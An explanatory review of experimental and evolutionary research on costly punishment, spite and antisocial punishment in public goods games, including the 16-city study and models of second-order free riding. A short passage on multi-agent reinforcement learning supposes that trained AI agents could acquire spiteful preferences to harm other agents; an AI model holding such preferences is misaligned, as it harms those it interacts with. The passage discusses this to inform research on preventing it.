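# Punishment, spite and antisocial punishment as companions of cooperation

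## What do punishment, revenge, spite and antisocial punishment mean?

People who cooperate in groups also harm one another, even at a loss to themselves. They punish members who contribute too little, take revenge on people who have wronged them, and occasionally punish the members who contribute most. Most research has focused on the punishment of low contributors, because it seems to help explain how unrelated people cooperate at all. But an arrangement that lets contributors punish a free rider (someone who shares in the common benefit but contributes little or nothing) also lets the free rider punish them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* and found people punishing cooperators in all of them.

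Economists, psychologists and biologists define punishment, revenge and spite differently. Whether selection favours these harmful dispositions together with cooperation, or they only happen to occur beside it, depends a good deal on which definitions one uses.

### The public goods game

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the public goods game. Each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally. In the version that Herrmann and colleagues used, four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens, worth real money, and decide at the same moment. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not that player paid anything in. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player i as

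πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with 0 < a < 1 < na

Here y is the endowment, gᵢ the player's own contribution, n the number of players and a the return to each player per token. The two inequalities create the dilemma. Because a is below 1, a player loses part of every token contributed (here 0.6 tokens). Because na is above 1 (here 1.6), the group as a whole gains from each contribution. So a player who cares only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, whatever the others do, but the group earns most when everybody contributes everything.

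If all four contribute their 20 tokens, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute and one does not, the pot holds 60 tokens, the free rider ends with 20 + 24 = 44, and each contributor ends with 24. Compared with full contribution, the free rider gains 12 tokens and each of the other three loses 8.

In a second stage, players can use costly punishment, which means paying to make someone else lose more. Each player sees what the others contributed and may assign up to ten deduction points to any of them. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, so player i's final earnings are πᵢ, minus the points i assigns, minus three times the points i receives. Four points take 12 tokens from the free rider, which cancels the gain from defecting. Five points leave the free rider with 29 tokens, 3 fewer than contributing would have earned.

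A contributor who pays for all five of those points ends with 19 tokens, fewer than if the whole group had kept its money. The other two contributors still have 24. They are second-order free riders, people who contribute but leave the cost of punishing to others. If the free rider contributes fully in the next round, each contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32. The extra 8 tokens more than repay the five the punisher spent, and the two who spent nothing on punishment gain the same amount.

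If the free rider spends the five points on one of the contributors, the free rider drops from 44 to 39 and the contributor from 24 to 9, less than half of what the contributor started with. Such attacks also weaken the threat against free riders, because each point that players expect to receive for contributing cancels one that they expect for free riding. Before deductions, keeping all 20 tokens always earns a player 12 more than contributing them, so contributing pays only if the player expects free riding to draw at least five more points than contributing would.

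The price of punishment differs between experiments, which matters when comparing results. In Fehr and Gächter's earlier design, each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Three points cost 4 tokens and would take 13.2 tokens from a free rider who holds 44, but only 7.2 from a contributor who holds 24. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, note that under percentage fines like this, punishers can hurt defectors more than they can hurt other cooperators, so a bias towards punishing free riders may partly reflect the greater loss each token inflicts on them.

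### Classifying the act

The terms "prosocial punishment" and "antisocial punishment" describe only who did what to whom. Prosocial punishment is costly punishment of people who contribute less than the punisher. Antisocial punishment is costly punishment of people who contribute as much as the punisher or more. Herrmann and colleagues include equal contributors because they have treated the group at least as well as the punisher has. By this definition, a free rider who punishes another free rider commits antisocial punishment, even though the fine might push the target to contribute. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, an experiment whose participants included Gitanos, counts only punishment of people who contributed more than the punisher. Figures for "antisocial punishment" from different papers may therefore cover different acts.

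The label also depends on the game. In some games the smallest contribution determines everyone's return, so tokens above that minimum are wasted. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* still classes punishment by high contributors in these games as social, but because it promotes cooperation rather than because it penalises free riding.

Third-party punishment is costly punishment by an observer whom the offence did not harm. Counter-punishment is punishing someone because they punished you. It is hard to observe. The players in the 16 cities, for example, never learned who had punished them, so anyone who wanted to retaliate had to guess, and the high contributors were the most likely suspects.

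We cannot conclude from any of these labels that the punisher is a hostile person. *The cost of noise* reports that average spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 monetary units in the control group to 0.93 in the group with the most random disturbance. At least some of the antisocial punishment in that study therefore came from playing under uncertainty.

### Classifying the motive

In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) distinguish punishment from spite by the purpose of the harm. A punisher harms someone to change how that person behaves later, while for a spiteful person the harm is the goal and any benefit that follows is secondary. Their definition of punishment therefore depends on motive, whereas economists use "costly punishment" for the act regardless of motive.

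A spiteful preference is wanting others to be worse off for its own sake, either always or only under some conditions. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses nearly this definition. It includes a general wish to harm others, a wish to harm members of a particular group, and vengefulness, which is wanting to harm those who have wronged you for its own sake and not only to deter them. Someone who punishes rule-breakers purely to keep them in line has no spiteful preference under this definition, however harsh the penalty.

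Writers disagree on whether vengefulness is a kind of spite. *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, reports that captive chimpanzees knocked food away from another chimpanzee that had stolen from them, but not when they were merely worse off. Macé and colleagues' definition treats vengefulness as spite with a trigger, so a vengeful chimpanzee would also be spiteful. Watson and colleagues cite the chimpanzees' response to theft as punishment, and contrast it with the behavior of capuchin monkeys, which were equally likely to remove a better-off partner's food however the partner had got it. The chimpanzees' behavior fits both revenge and punishment, because an animal that wanted to hurt the thief and one that wanted to prevent the next theft would both knock the food away.

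*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) explains that human experiments have the same problem, and that the one-for-three price of punishment makes it worse. If a contributor with 24 tokens spends ten to punish a free rider with 44, the free rider loses 30 and both end with 14. With that one act, the contributor has retaliated, perhaps deterred the free rider, and closed the gap in earnings.

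Claessens and colleagues therefore gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six games that separate these reasons. In each game, another player may steal 20 pence, and the participant can pay to reduce that player's money. One version charges 10 pence to remove 10 pence. Punishment then leaves the gap between the two players unchanged, so someone who cares only about the gap has no reason to pay, but someone who wants revenge still does. In another version, a computer decides whether the theft happens, so there is nobody to deter, but someone who wants to get even with whoever holds the money may still pay.

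The researchers compared each person's twelve decisions with nine possible strategies and found that the most common was never to punish. A "competitive" player punishes whenever doing so improves his or her relative position, and an "antisocial" one punishes only people who did no harm. A competitive player would also often commit antisocial punishment as Herrmann and colleagues define it, so it helps to distinguish the act from the motive.

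### Classifying the effect on survival

Biologists also ask how the same behaviour affects the number of offspring the actor leaves. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) sets out the four standard categories. An act is mutually beneficial if it raises the reproduction of both actor and recipient, altruistic if it lowers the actor's and raises the recipient's, selfish if it does the reverse, and spiteful if it lowers both. Biologists measure these effects over the actor's whole life, so a harmful act that sets the actor back today but brings a net gain by next year is not spite.

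This rule excludes many apparent cases of spite. Some gulls, for example, kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, classify this as selfish because the killer spends some energy but faces less competition afterwards.

"Spite" has two senses. Evolutionary spite lowers the lifetime reproduction of both actor and victim, and it can spread only under special conditions of relatedness. Psychological spite is harm that someone inflicts for its own sake at a short-term loss, and it may or may not help them in the long run. Experimenters can hope to observe spiteful behaviour, which is an act that harms another at a loss to the actor, with no later gain to the actor. A person can have a spiteful preference without behaving spitefully, for example if they love to see a rival fail and profit when it happens.

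The term "altruistic punishment" has caused the most trouble. In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), it means punishment that costs the punisher and brings no material gain, and the paper's evidence points to anger and similar emotions towards defectors as the mechanism. West and colleagues object that this explains how people come to punish but not why the tendency evolved. In the biological sense, punishment is selfish if it makes the target cooperate more and the punisher benefits, altruistic if the target's better behaviour benefits the punisher's relatives, and spiteful if it helps those relatives by weakening their competitors. They recommend dropping the word "altruistic" until someone has worked out which of these applies. "Prosocial punishment" is safer because it refers only to the target's contribution.

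A well-known biological definition, which Clutton-Brock and Parker proposed and Raihani and Bshary restate, instead includes the benefit. The target must have cheated, the victim must have harmed the cheat at a loss to itself, and the cheat must then have cooperated more, to the victim's eventual gain. On that definition, the free rider's five points against a contributor are not punishment, and neither is a fine in the last round of a game, when the players will not meet again. Raihani and Bshary also warn against treating tokens given up in a game as losses of evolutionary fitness. A taste for punishing might have spread because it left punishers better off than their rivals, even if it changed nobody's later behaviour.

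The distinction between motive and survival also applies to artificial agents. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, developers train several AI agents in a shared environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. Macé and colleagues compare this to evolutionary models in which individuals act on their own preferences while selection acts on the resulting fitness. An agent might come out of training wanting to harm defectors even though its developers rewarded only its own score.

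Whether an attacker benefits from harming another player depends on how scores determine who survives. Suppose two contributors hold 24 tokens each, and one spends 1 to make the other lose 3. The attacker now has 23 tokens and the other has 21. The attacker has lost earnings but moved ahead under relative-payoff selection, in which individuals or strategies survive according to how they rank against others, not how much they earn.

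### Three forms of coselection, and coexistence

Coselection means that two traits spread under the same selection pressure. Cooperation and the harmful dispositions could be coselected for more than one reason, and each reason requires different evidence.

Cooperation and punishment may depend on each other. Cooperation may last only where somebody punishes free riders, and punishing may be worthwhile only where there is cooperation to protect. Researchers can test this by removing one of the two. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* reports that cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. This is good evidence that contributions in the laboratory depend on the threat of punishment, but much weaker evidence about how the two dispositions evolved. It does not bear on spite.

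Cooperation and punishment may both come from one disposition, such as a taste for fairness that leads people to contribute and to punish those who do not. In that case, the people who cooperate most should also be the ones who punish free riders. Raihani and Bshary cite several studies that failed to find this, including a one-shot public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators. Martínez and Maner, in *Individual differences in spite predict costly third-party punishment*, report four studies in which spiteful people were more willing to pay to punish selfishness. These findings suggest that punishment may be more likely to share a cause with spite than with cooperation, though a correlation across individuals cannot establish a common cause.

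Whether cooperation and punishment are inherited together also affects whether they can spread. *Spite versus cheats* studies *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that makes toxins which could kill cheating strains in the experiment. In the model, if cooperation and this sort of punishment are not inherited together, punishment can prosper in a structured population once it is fairly common, but it cannot spread when rare. If they are inherited together, punishment can in theory spread even when rare.

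In the remaining form of coselection, the same environment rewards two separate traits. For example, repeated dealings with the same partners reward both returning favours and returning injuries, though an individual could have either habit without the other. In this form, a change in the environment should shift both traits, but selecting directly for one in an environment that does not reward the other should leave the other unchanged.

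Finally, cooperation and harming others may merely coexist. Harming others might have separate causes, such as rivalry over rank, and persist in cooperative groups because nothing has eliminated it. In that case, removing it would not reduce cooperation and might increase it.

Comparing societies cannot settle which of these three forms of coselection is at work, because any of them could make more cooperative societies more punitive, as could chance or some third factor. Comparing individuals helps to test whether cooperation and punishment come from a single disposition. To test the other forms, researchers need to intervene, and with people they can do little more than change the rules of a game. In simulations, or when training AI agents, they can delete a trait or change the selection rule and rerun the whole process. The answer matters to developers who want cooperative agents. If cooperation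 needs punishment, removing the capacity to punish will reduce cooperation. If both come from one disposition, training agents to cooperate will tend to make them punish too. If only the environment links them, developers can change the environment.

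## How does punishment sustain cooperation, and why can it sustain anything else?

In early 1996, Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds of the public goods game with the option to punish and ten without it, in an order that varied by session. Forty of the students, the "Partners", stayed in the same group of four throughout. The other 72, the "Strangers", were reshuffled after every round, so the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05 percent. Even Partners could not build individual reputations, because each player's screen listed the other three players' contributions in random order.

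If players cared only about money, and everyone knew it, the option to punish would make no difference. Punishing in the last round costs money and cannot change anything afterwards, so nobody would do it. Knowing that, nobody would contribute in the last round either, which removes any reason to punish in the round before, and so on back to the start. The students behaved very differently. These were their average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

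| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped in the first round in which players could punish each other. Players chose their contributions before anyone could punish, so they must have expected others to punish, and others did. A Partner who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to remove about two thirds of that round's earnings. After being punished, Partners who had kept some of their tokens raised their contribution in the next round in 89 percent of cases, and Strangers did so in 78 percent.

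In the opening round, groups that could punish earned roughly 40 percent less than groups that could not. Among Partners, the groups that could punish earned more from the fourth round onwards, but among Strangers they did so only in the last two rounds.

Strangers had a 0.05 percent chance of meeting the same person again, so some might have punished in the hope that they would. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions in which no two players met twice, and told the players so. Contributions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary Strangers. High contributors still did most of the punishing, and people still punished in the final round. In Fehr and Gächter's follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, players also never met twice, and punishment had the same effect on contributions.

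Anger is a plausible motive. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other students to imagine meeting a free rider who had contributed 2 francs. The students' median anger on a seven-point scale was 6 when everyone else had contributed between 14 and 18 francs, and 4 when everyone else had contributed between 3 and 7. Punishment among Partners also depended on the group's own standard, since a given shortfall from the others' average drew about the same punishment whether that average was high or low. But players punished shortfalls far more than excesses, so they were not simply punishing anyone who differed from the rest.

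### The second-order free-rider problem

A stranger who punishes a free rider makes a sacrifice that benefits other people, so it is hard to see how a willingness to punish could have spread, either by genetic inheritance or by people copying whoever does best.

Suppose every member of a group contributes and also punishes free riders. Anyone who free-rides then loses more to punishment than they save by not contributing, so free riding does not spread. But a member who contributes and never punishes gives nobody a reason to punish them. They earn the same as the punishers when there are no free riders, and slightly more when there is one to punish. If higher earners leave more offspring or attract more imitators, these members gradually replace the punishers. Punishment then becomes less of a threat, until free riders again save more than they lose. Free riders then spread and displace contributors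 of both kinds.

Punishing people who fail to punish does not obviously help. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out in *Why People Punish Defectors* that a person can then punish free riders but leave others to punish the non-punishers, which is another form of free riding.

Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, modeled the decline for hunter-gatherer bands that punish by ostracism. "Reciprocators" work and punish shirkers, "Cooperators" work but never punish, and "Selfish" members shirk as much as benefits them. Working lowers a member's fitness by 0.1 units and produces 0.2 units for the group to share. If ostracism lowers its victim's fitness by 0.3, Selfish members of a band of 20 stop shirking once roughly two thirds of the band are Reciprocators. Above that level there is nobody to punish and all three types do equally well, so nothing keeps the share of Reciprocators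 up. Below it, Cooperators always do better than Reciprocators. Without migration or competition between bands, the only stable outcome is a band in which everybody is Selfish.

### Punishing people who fail to punish

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, by Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, describes two models from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In one, punishment makes free riders cooperate afterwards. If punishers gain more from their share of the extra cooperation than they lose by punishing, they can spread when they are rare, but once they are common, others leave the punishing to them. The population settles into a mixture of punishers, contributors who do not punish, and free riders.

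In the other model, punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish, including second-order free riders. This can make cooperation stable, but it can also stabilise any other behaviour.

A simplified version of the condition makes the reason clear. Take a group of n people in which everyone follows a norm and punishes anyone who does not. Let c be the cost of following the norm and d the harm that a person's own compliance does to them through its effect on the group (negative if the effect is good). Each punisher pays k to take h from the target. Breaking the norm does not pay if

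(n − 1)h > c + d

and following the norm while refusing to punish someone who broke it does not pay if

(n − 2)h > k

The second condition assumes that the group interacts for long enough to punish each refusal in turn. Neither condition depends on whether the norm is good for the group, because the only part of the norm's effect that matters is the share that falls on the person deciding.

Suppose that custom requires each of ten households to light a large fire every month. The wood costs the household 6 units, and the smoke from each fire does 1 unit of damage to every household's crops, including its own. Each household loses 16 units a month. A household that stops on its own saves 7, but if each of the other nine spends 1 unit to make it lose 3, it loses 27. A household that lights its fire but refuses to join in the punishment saves 1 but loses 24 when the eight that did join in punish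 it too. No household can gain by changing its behaviour alone, although each would gain 16 if all ten stopped together.

If the smoke instead protected crops, adding 1 unit to each household's harvest, the custom would leave each household 4 units better off. A household that stopped would save 5 units and still lose 27, so the useful custom is only slightly more secure than the harmful one.

Having no custom is also stable. A lone enforcer spends 9 units to take 3 from each of the others, which is not enough to persuade any of them to light a fire. Which of these outcomes a group reaches depends on where it started, at least until something outside the group intervenes.

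The weak point is the assumption that people punish non-punishers. Krasnow and colleagues question whether real people do this. Henrich and Boyd think the version with infinitely many levels of punishment looks like a mathematical trick, since people would also have to punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end.

### Making punishment cheap enough

Contributing costs the same however many others contribute, but punishing costs little when there are few free riders. In the public goods game with one-for-three punishment, a player who contributes everything gives up 12 tokens every round. A player who spends five tokens punishing each free rider, and meets one every 20 rounds, pays an average of 0.25 tokens a round. In a cooperative group, a contributor who punishes therefore earns only slightly less than one who never does.

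In 2003, Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson built on this difference with a model in which groups sometimes go extinct and those that maintain cooperation are more likely to survive. Selection between groups is usually too weak to offset the disadvantage of contributing, but it can more easily offset the small disadvantage of punishing. The punishers then make contributing worthwhile.

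Bowles and Gintis showed that a similar process works without frequent group extinctions. They simulated 20 bands of 20 people, all Selfish at the start. The mutation rate was 1 percent, and each period newcomers equal to 3 percent of a band's size joined it. Reciprocators arose by mutation and spread. Over 25 runs of 30,000 periods, the population settled at roughly equal numbers of Reciprocators, Cooperators and Selfish members. Cooperators kept displacing Reciprocators, but bands that lost too many Reciprocators filled up with shirkers, who then displaced the Cooperators. Bands still competed, because any band that fell below six members broke up and migrants from the most populous bands took its place.

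Henrich and Boyd rely on conformity instead. People in their model copy successful individuals but also have some tendency to copy the majority. If p₀ is the share of people who cooperate, it changes by

Δp₀ = p₀(1 − p₀)[(1 − α)β(b_C − b_D) + α(2p₀ − 1)]

where b_C and b_D are the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, β scales the difference between them to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the strength of conformity. The last term favours cooperation when most people already cooperate. Without punishment, defectors always earn more and the scaled difference is −1, so conformity can protect cooperation only if α is above one half. The two researchers rule this out as unrealistic, because in so conformist a society no new practice could ever catch on.

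Protecting punishment takes much less. Suppose everyone means to cooperate and to punish, but each person fails to do so with a small probability e. Punishing costs φ and takes ρ from the target. The amount of conformity needed to keep people punishing defectors is then about eφ/ρ. If people also punish those who fail to punish, and so on up to level i, the amount needed at the top level is about

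αᵢ ≈ (eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i−1)

where N is the size of the group. With a 1 percent error rate, 20 people and the one-for-three price, the threshold is 0.33 percent at the first level, 0.07 percent at the second and 0.013 percent at the third. As long as Ne is below 1, even very weak conformity is enough at some level, because the top level of punishment applies only after several people have made mistakes in succession. Once punishment is secure at that level, it makes punishing worthwhile at the level below, and so on down to the punishment of defectors. Cooperation follows if that punishment, with some help from conformity, outweighs the cost of cooperating.

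This removes the need for infinitely many levels, but the norm is still just as arbitrary. In the model, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is (1 − e)[Np₁(1 − e)ρ − C], where p₁ is the share of people who punish defectors and C is the cost of cooperating. The group benefit from cooperation is absent from this expression because defectors receive the same share of it as cooperators. The norm would therefore be equally stable if following it harmed the group.

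A norm's benefit to the group matters only when groups compete. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable, and they use cultural group selection to explain why cooperation should win. Productive groups may grow faster or win wars. People in poor groups may also copy their richer neighbours, which can spread a useful norm without anyone dying. A harmful norm would lose out through such copying, but only where people have contact with a group that does better.

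Conformity cannot explain how punishers get started, because it works against them while they are rare, which is also when free riders are most common and punishers lose most by punishing. Reciprocators did spread from a rare start in Bowles and Gintis's simulations, and in 2010 Boyd, Gintis and Bowles proposed another route, coordinated punishment, in which people punish only if enough others will join them. The blogger Dienekes (2010) compares this to a sheriff raising a posse. One person who goes after a gang of criminals will probably die and achieve nothing, while each member of a large posse runs less risk and is more likely to succeed. Willing punishers can therefore hold back until there are enough of them. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* presents the model as a way for cooperation to survive cheats who would otherwise prosper, but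 coordination makes it just as efficient to punish a harmless neighbour.

### The dispute over group selection

Krasnow and colleagues argue that selection between groups is unnecessary and that earlier models made punishment seem less advantageous than it is. In many of those models, punishment reduces a free rider's fitness but never leads the free rider to cooperate. Punishers must also punish every free rider every time, even though one punishment might have been enough, and this becomes more wasteful as groups grow.

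Their simulated agents instead inherit two probabilities, one of cooperating and one of punishing a free rider, and each can evolve to any value from 0 to 100 percent. Once punished, an agent cooperates whenever the punisher is present. Agents also belong to several overlapping groups during their lives, so punishers always have new free riders to reform. Under these conditions, cooperation and punishment evolved together through individual advantage alone, even in fairly large groups.

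This is a serious alternative because it needs no special assumptions about how often groups die out or copy one another, though it does require punishers to get something back. The Zurich experiments cannot decide between the two accounts. They show that people punish without expecting a return, since the students punished others they would never meet again. But a disposition to punish that evolved where people usually did meet again, and where punishing brought a return, could easily persist in the laboratory.

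Henrich and Boyd do not defend genetic group selection for humans either, because they think too many people moved between groups for genetic differences between the groups to last. The disagreement is mainly about whether differences in cultural norms last long enough, and affect success strongly enough, for these models to work.

### Consequences for coselection

On either account, the disposition to punish helps cooperation last. This is the form of coselection in which one trait needs the other. The models are not evidence that cooperation and punishment come from a single disposition. Krasnow and colleagues let the probabilities of cooperating and punishing evolve independently, and a person in Henrich and Boyd's main model can cooperate without punishing. Henrich and Boyd also consider a gene that makes people less likely to fail to cooperate or to punish. They find that it usually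 spreads once cooperation is established, because it protects its carriers from punishment. But they assume that one gene affects both traits, so its spread does not show whether the traits share a cause in real people.

The models also do little to explain why punishers should target free riders in particular, since in most of them the researchers specify that punishers do. Krasnow and colleagues, for instance, do not let their agents punish cooperators, and they acknowledge that allowing it can change how the traits evolve. Their account does restrict the target somewhat, because punishing someone benefits the punisher only if that person then acts in the punisher's favor. The person might do so by contributing to the common pot, but also by working for the punisher alone. Where people punish whatever breaks the local norm, even that restriction is absent, and if the norm is to contribute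 little, they may punish the person who contributes most.

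## How often are cooperators punished in different societies?

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe, where players seldom punish high contributors. To find out whether people elsewhere behave the same way, Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from 40 in Melbourne to 152 in Samara, Russia. They chose societies that differed as widely as possible, but students of similar age and class background who mostly did not know each other. Differences in behaviour would then more likely reflect the society than the kind of person who took part.

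Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

### Results from the 16 cities

Students punished free riders about equally everywhere, and the differences between cities were barely significant. In Boston, for example, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had contributed 11 to 20 less. Antisocial punishment varied far more. Students in Boston hardly used it, while students in some other cities punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more just as harshly as people who had contributed less.

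Suleiman and Samid (2021), in *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, reanalysed the raw data and sorted all 1,120 students by whom they had punished over the ten rounds. The table shows the share of students in each city who committed antisocial punishment at least once, calculated from Suleiman and Samid's counts. It also lists the average contributions, out of 20 tokens, that Herrmann and colleagues report.

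| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Students who punished an equal or higher contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 14% |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 21% |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 36% |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 34% |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 32% |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 39% |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 27% |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 30% |
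| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 32% |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 49% |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 59% |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 57% |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 79% |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 50% |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 60% |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 66% |

Altogether, 43 percent of the students punished an equal or higher contributor at least once.

When players could not punish, average contributions were fairly similar across cities, and students in Minsk and Muscat contributed more than students in Boston. When they could punish, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. A city's average without punishment was a poor guide to its average with punishment (the rank correlation is only about 0.3). Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni also conclude that cultural background affects cooperation most when players can punish.

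Students contributed less in cities where they spent more on antisocial punishment. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that the two rankings of cities were exact opposites. Cities with more antisocial punishment also gained less from the option to punish (−0.76). That option raised contributions in only 11 of the 16 cities, and in some of those the evidence was weak. Earlier experiments of the same type in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

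Students in the worst-affected cities would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished, which would have left each player with 20 tokens a round. Based on Suleiman and Samid's figures, the average player in Muscat earned about 11 tokens a round after punishment, compared with 28 in Boston.

Free riders also responded less to punishment in these cities. In all but one city, players who were fined for contributing less than their group's average tended to contribute more in the next round, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11 cities. The increase tended to be smaller where antisocial punishment was more common (correlation −0.87), perhaps because fines for contributing offset the fines for free riding. Herrmann and colleagues add that students in some cities may have felt less ashamed of being fined.

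These results count against the idea that cooperation and antisocial punishment go together, at least at the level of whole societies, because the students who cooperated most when they could punish lived in the cities with the least antisocial punishment. Punishment of free riders, however, was associated with more cooperation. Across all the groups, Herrmann and colleagues found that each additional point of average punishment aimed at lower contributors went with about 0.5 tokens more in average contributions over rounds two to ten, while each additional point of antisocial punishment went with 2.2 tokens less, after they allowed for the group's first-round contributions. When they compared groups only with others in the same city, the increase hardly changed and the decrease shrank to 1.3 tokens, so national differences cannot explain the whole association.

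### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether a society's norms of civic cooperation and its rule of law might explain why its students punish cooperators. They measured the norms with the World Values Survey, which asks people how justifiable they think it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares on public transport. The highest score, 10, means "never justified", and national averages in the study ranged from 6.91 to 9.79. They measured the rule of law with an index that combines indicators of contract enforcement, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime. Scores on this index ranged from −1.23 to 1.96.

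They then estimated how these scores relate to the punishment points that one player assigns to another, controlling for everyone's contributions, the round and the students' backgrounds. With both scores in the model, the coefficients were:

| | Punishment of lower contributors | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of civic cooperation | +0.371 | −0.740 |
| Rule of law | +0.067 (not significant) | −0.618 |

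The signs of the coefficients matter more here than their sizes. Most players assign no points most of the time, and the Tobit regression estimates an underlying inclination to punish. A coefficient of −0.740 therefore does not mean three quarters of a point less punishment.

Where people disapprove more strongly of cheating the public, students punish free riders more and cooperators less. Where the rule of law is stronger, students also punish cooperators less, but their punishment of free riders does not clearly differ. Herrmann and colleagues infer that effective courts and informal punishment support each other, though one might have expected people to rely on informal punishment mainly where courts are weak.

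The evidence for these national explanations is weaker than it appears. The regressions use up to about 20,000 individual decisions, but every student in a city has the same national score, and there are only 15 countries to compare because Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland. The margins of error account for similarities among players in the same group, but not among groups in the same city, which probably makes the national scores look like more reliable predictors than they are.

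Antisocial punishment was also higher in more collectivist societies, where people deal mostly within close networks, and the students were strangers to each other. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* builds on this idea and suggests that people are less likely to punish cooperators they see as part of their own group. With 15 countries, it is very hard to separate this explanation from those based on the rule of law or civic norms, because many national characteristics go together.

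### Cause and effect

The correlation of −0.90 could arise because antisocial punishment discourages people from contributing, because low contributions encourage antisocial punishment, or because something else causes both.

Students in the cities where antisocial punishment later became common contributed less in the first round, before anyone had punished (a rank correlation of −0.78). This timing does not settle the question, because they may have anticipated the punishment, and they may also have brought a general distrust of strangers that made them both contribute less and punish more indiscriminately.

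*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* provides some evidence against the idea that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment. The experimenters varied how many people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Antisocial punishment rose when cooperation was high. If the same is true of groups, low contributions probably didn't cause the antisocial punishment in Athens or Muscat, and it becomes more plausible that the punishment kept contributions down. But people may behave differently in groups of four than in pairs, particularly if groups put more pressure on them to conform.

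### Who counts as a cooperator?

Herrmann and colleagues count punishment as antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Any punishment by a player who contributes nothing therefore counts as antisocial, even when the target is another free rider. This matters most in the cities where contributions were lowest.

Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, therefore reanalysed the data by the target's contribution, without comparing it with the punisher's. People who contributed more did not receive more punishment in any of the 16 cities. They usually received less, but in Riyadh and Muscat a player's contribution made no significant difference. Players who contributed nothing sometimes punished cooperators, though less often than they punished each other.

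Andrews's results somewhat change the picture of the worst cities. Students there did not single out the most generous players, but they punished generous players no less than free riders, so punishment was useless as an incentive to contribute. Some players still punished people who had contributed more than they had. Those who contributed between 1 and 9 tokens were more willing to punish full contributors than those who contributed between 10 and 19.

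Andrews also describes an earlier reanalysis by Fu and Putterman (2018), who counted only punishment of people who had contributed more than their group's average, which excludes cases of one free rider punishing another. Punishment of these above-average contributors still varied between cities and was associated with lower cooperation, so the main result does not depend on counting equal contributors as cooperators.

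Suleiman and Samid's sorting makes the punishers seem less opposed to cooperation. Of the 477 students who punished an equal or higher contributor, 395 also punished lower contributors. The other 82, 7 percent of all students, punished only equal or higher contributors. In Muscat, 63 percent punished both kinds of contributor, compared with 11 percent in Boston. Suleiman and Samid call these people "norm-keepers" and suggest that in some societies the norm favours a middling contribution, so people punish anyone who gives more or less. If they are right, punishment in those societies upholds a norm that does the group little good, as Boyd and Richerson's model allows.

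The label "norm-keeper" may be too generous. The four categories cover every student, so someone who punished free riders nine times and an equal contributor once would apparently count as a norm-keeper, as would someone who punished at random. Suleiman and Samid themselves mention a dislike of unequal earnings as another possible explanation.

They also report that the share of punishers who punished only free riders correlates strongly with a city's contributions (0.86) and earnings (0.96). Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. A student who contributes 20 tokens cannot punish a higher contributor, and one who contributes nothing cannot punish a lower one. High contributions therefore make it easier to count as someone who punishes only free riders, whatever effect such people have on the rest of the group.

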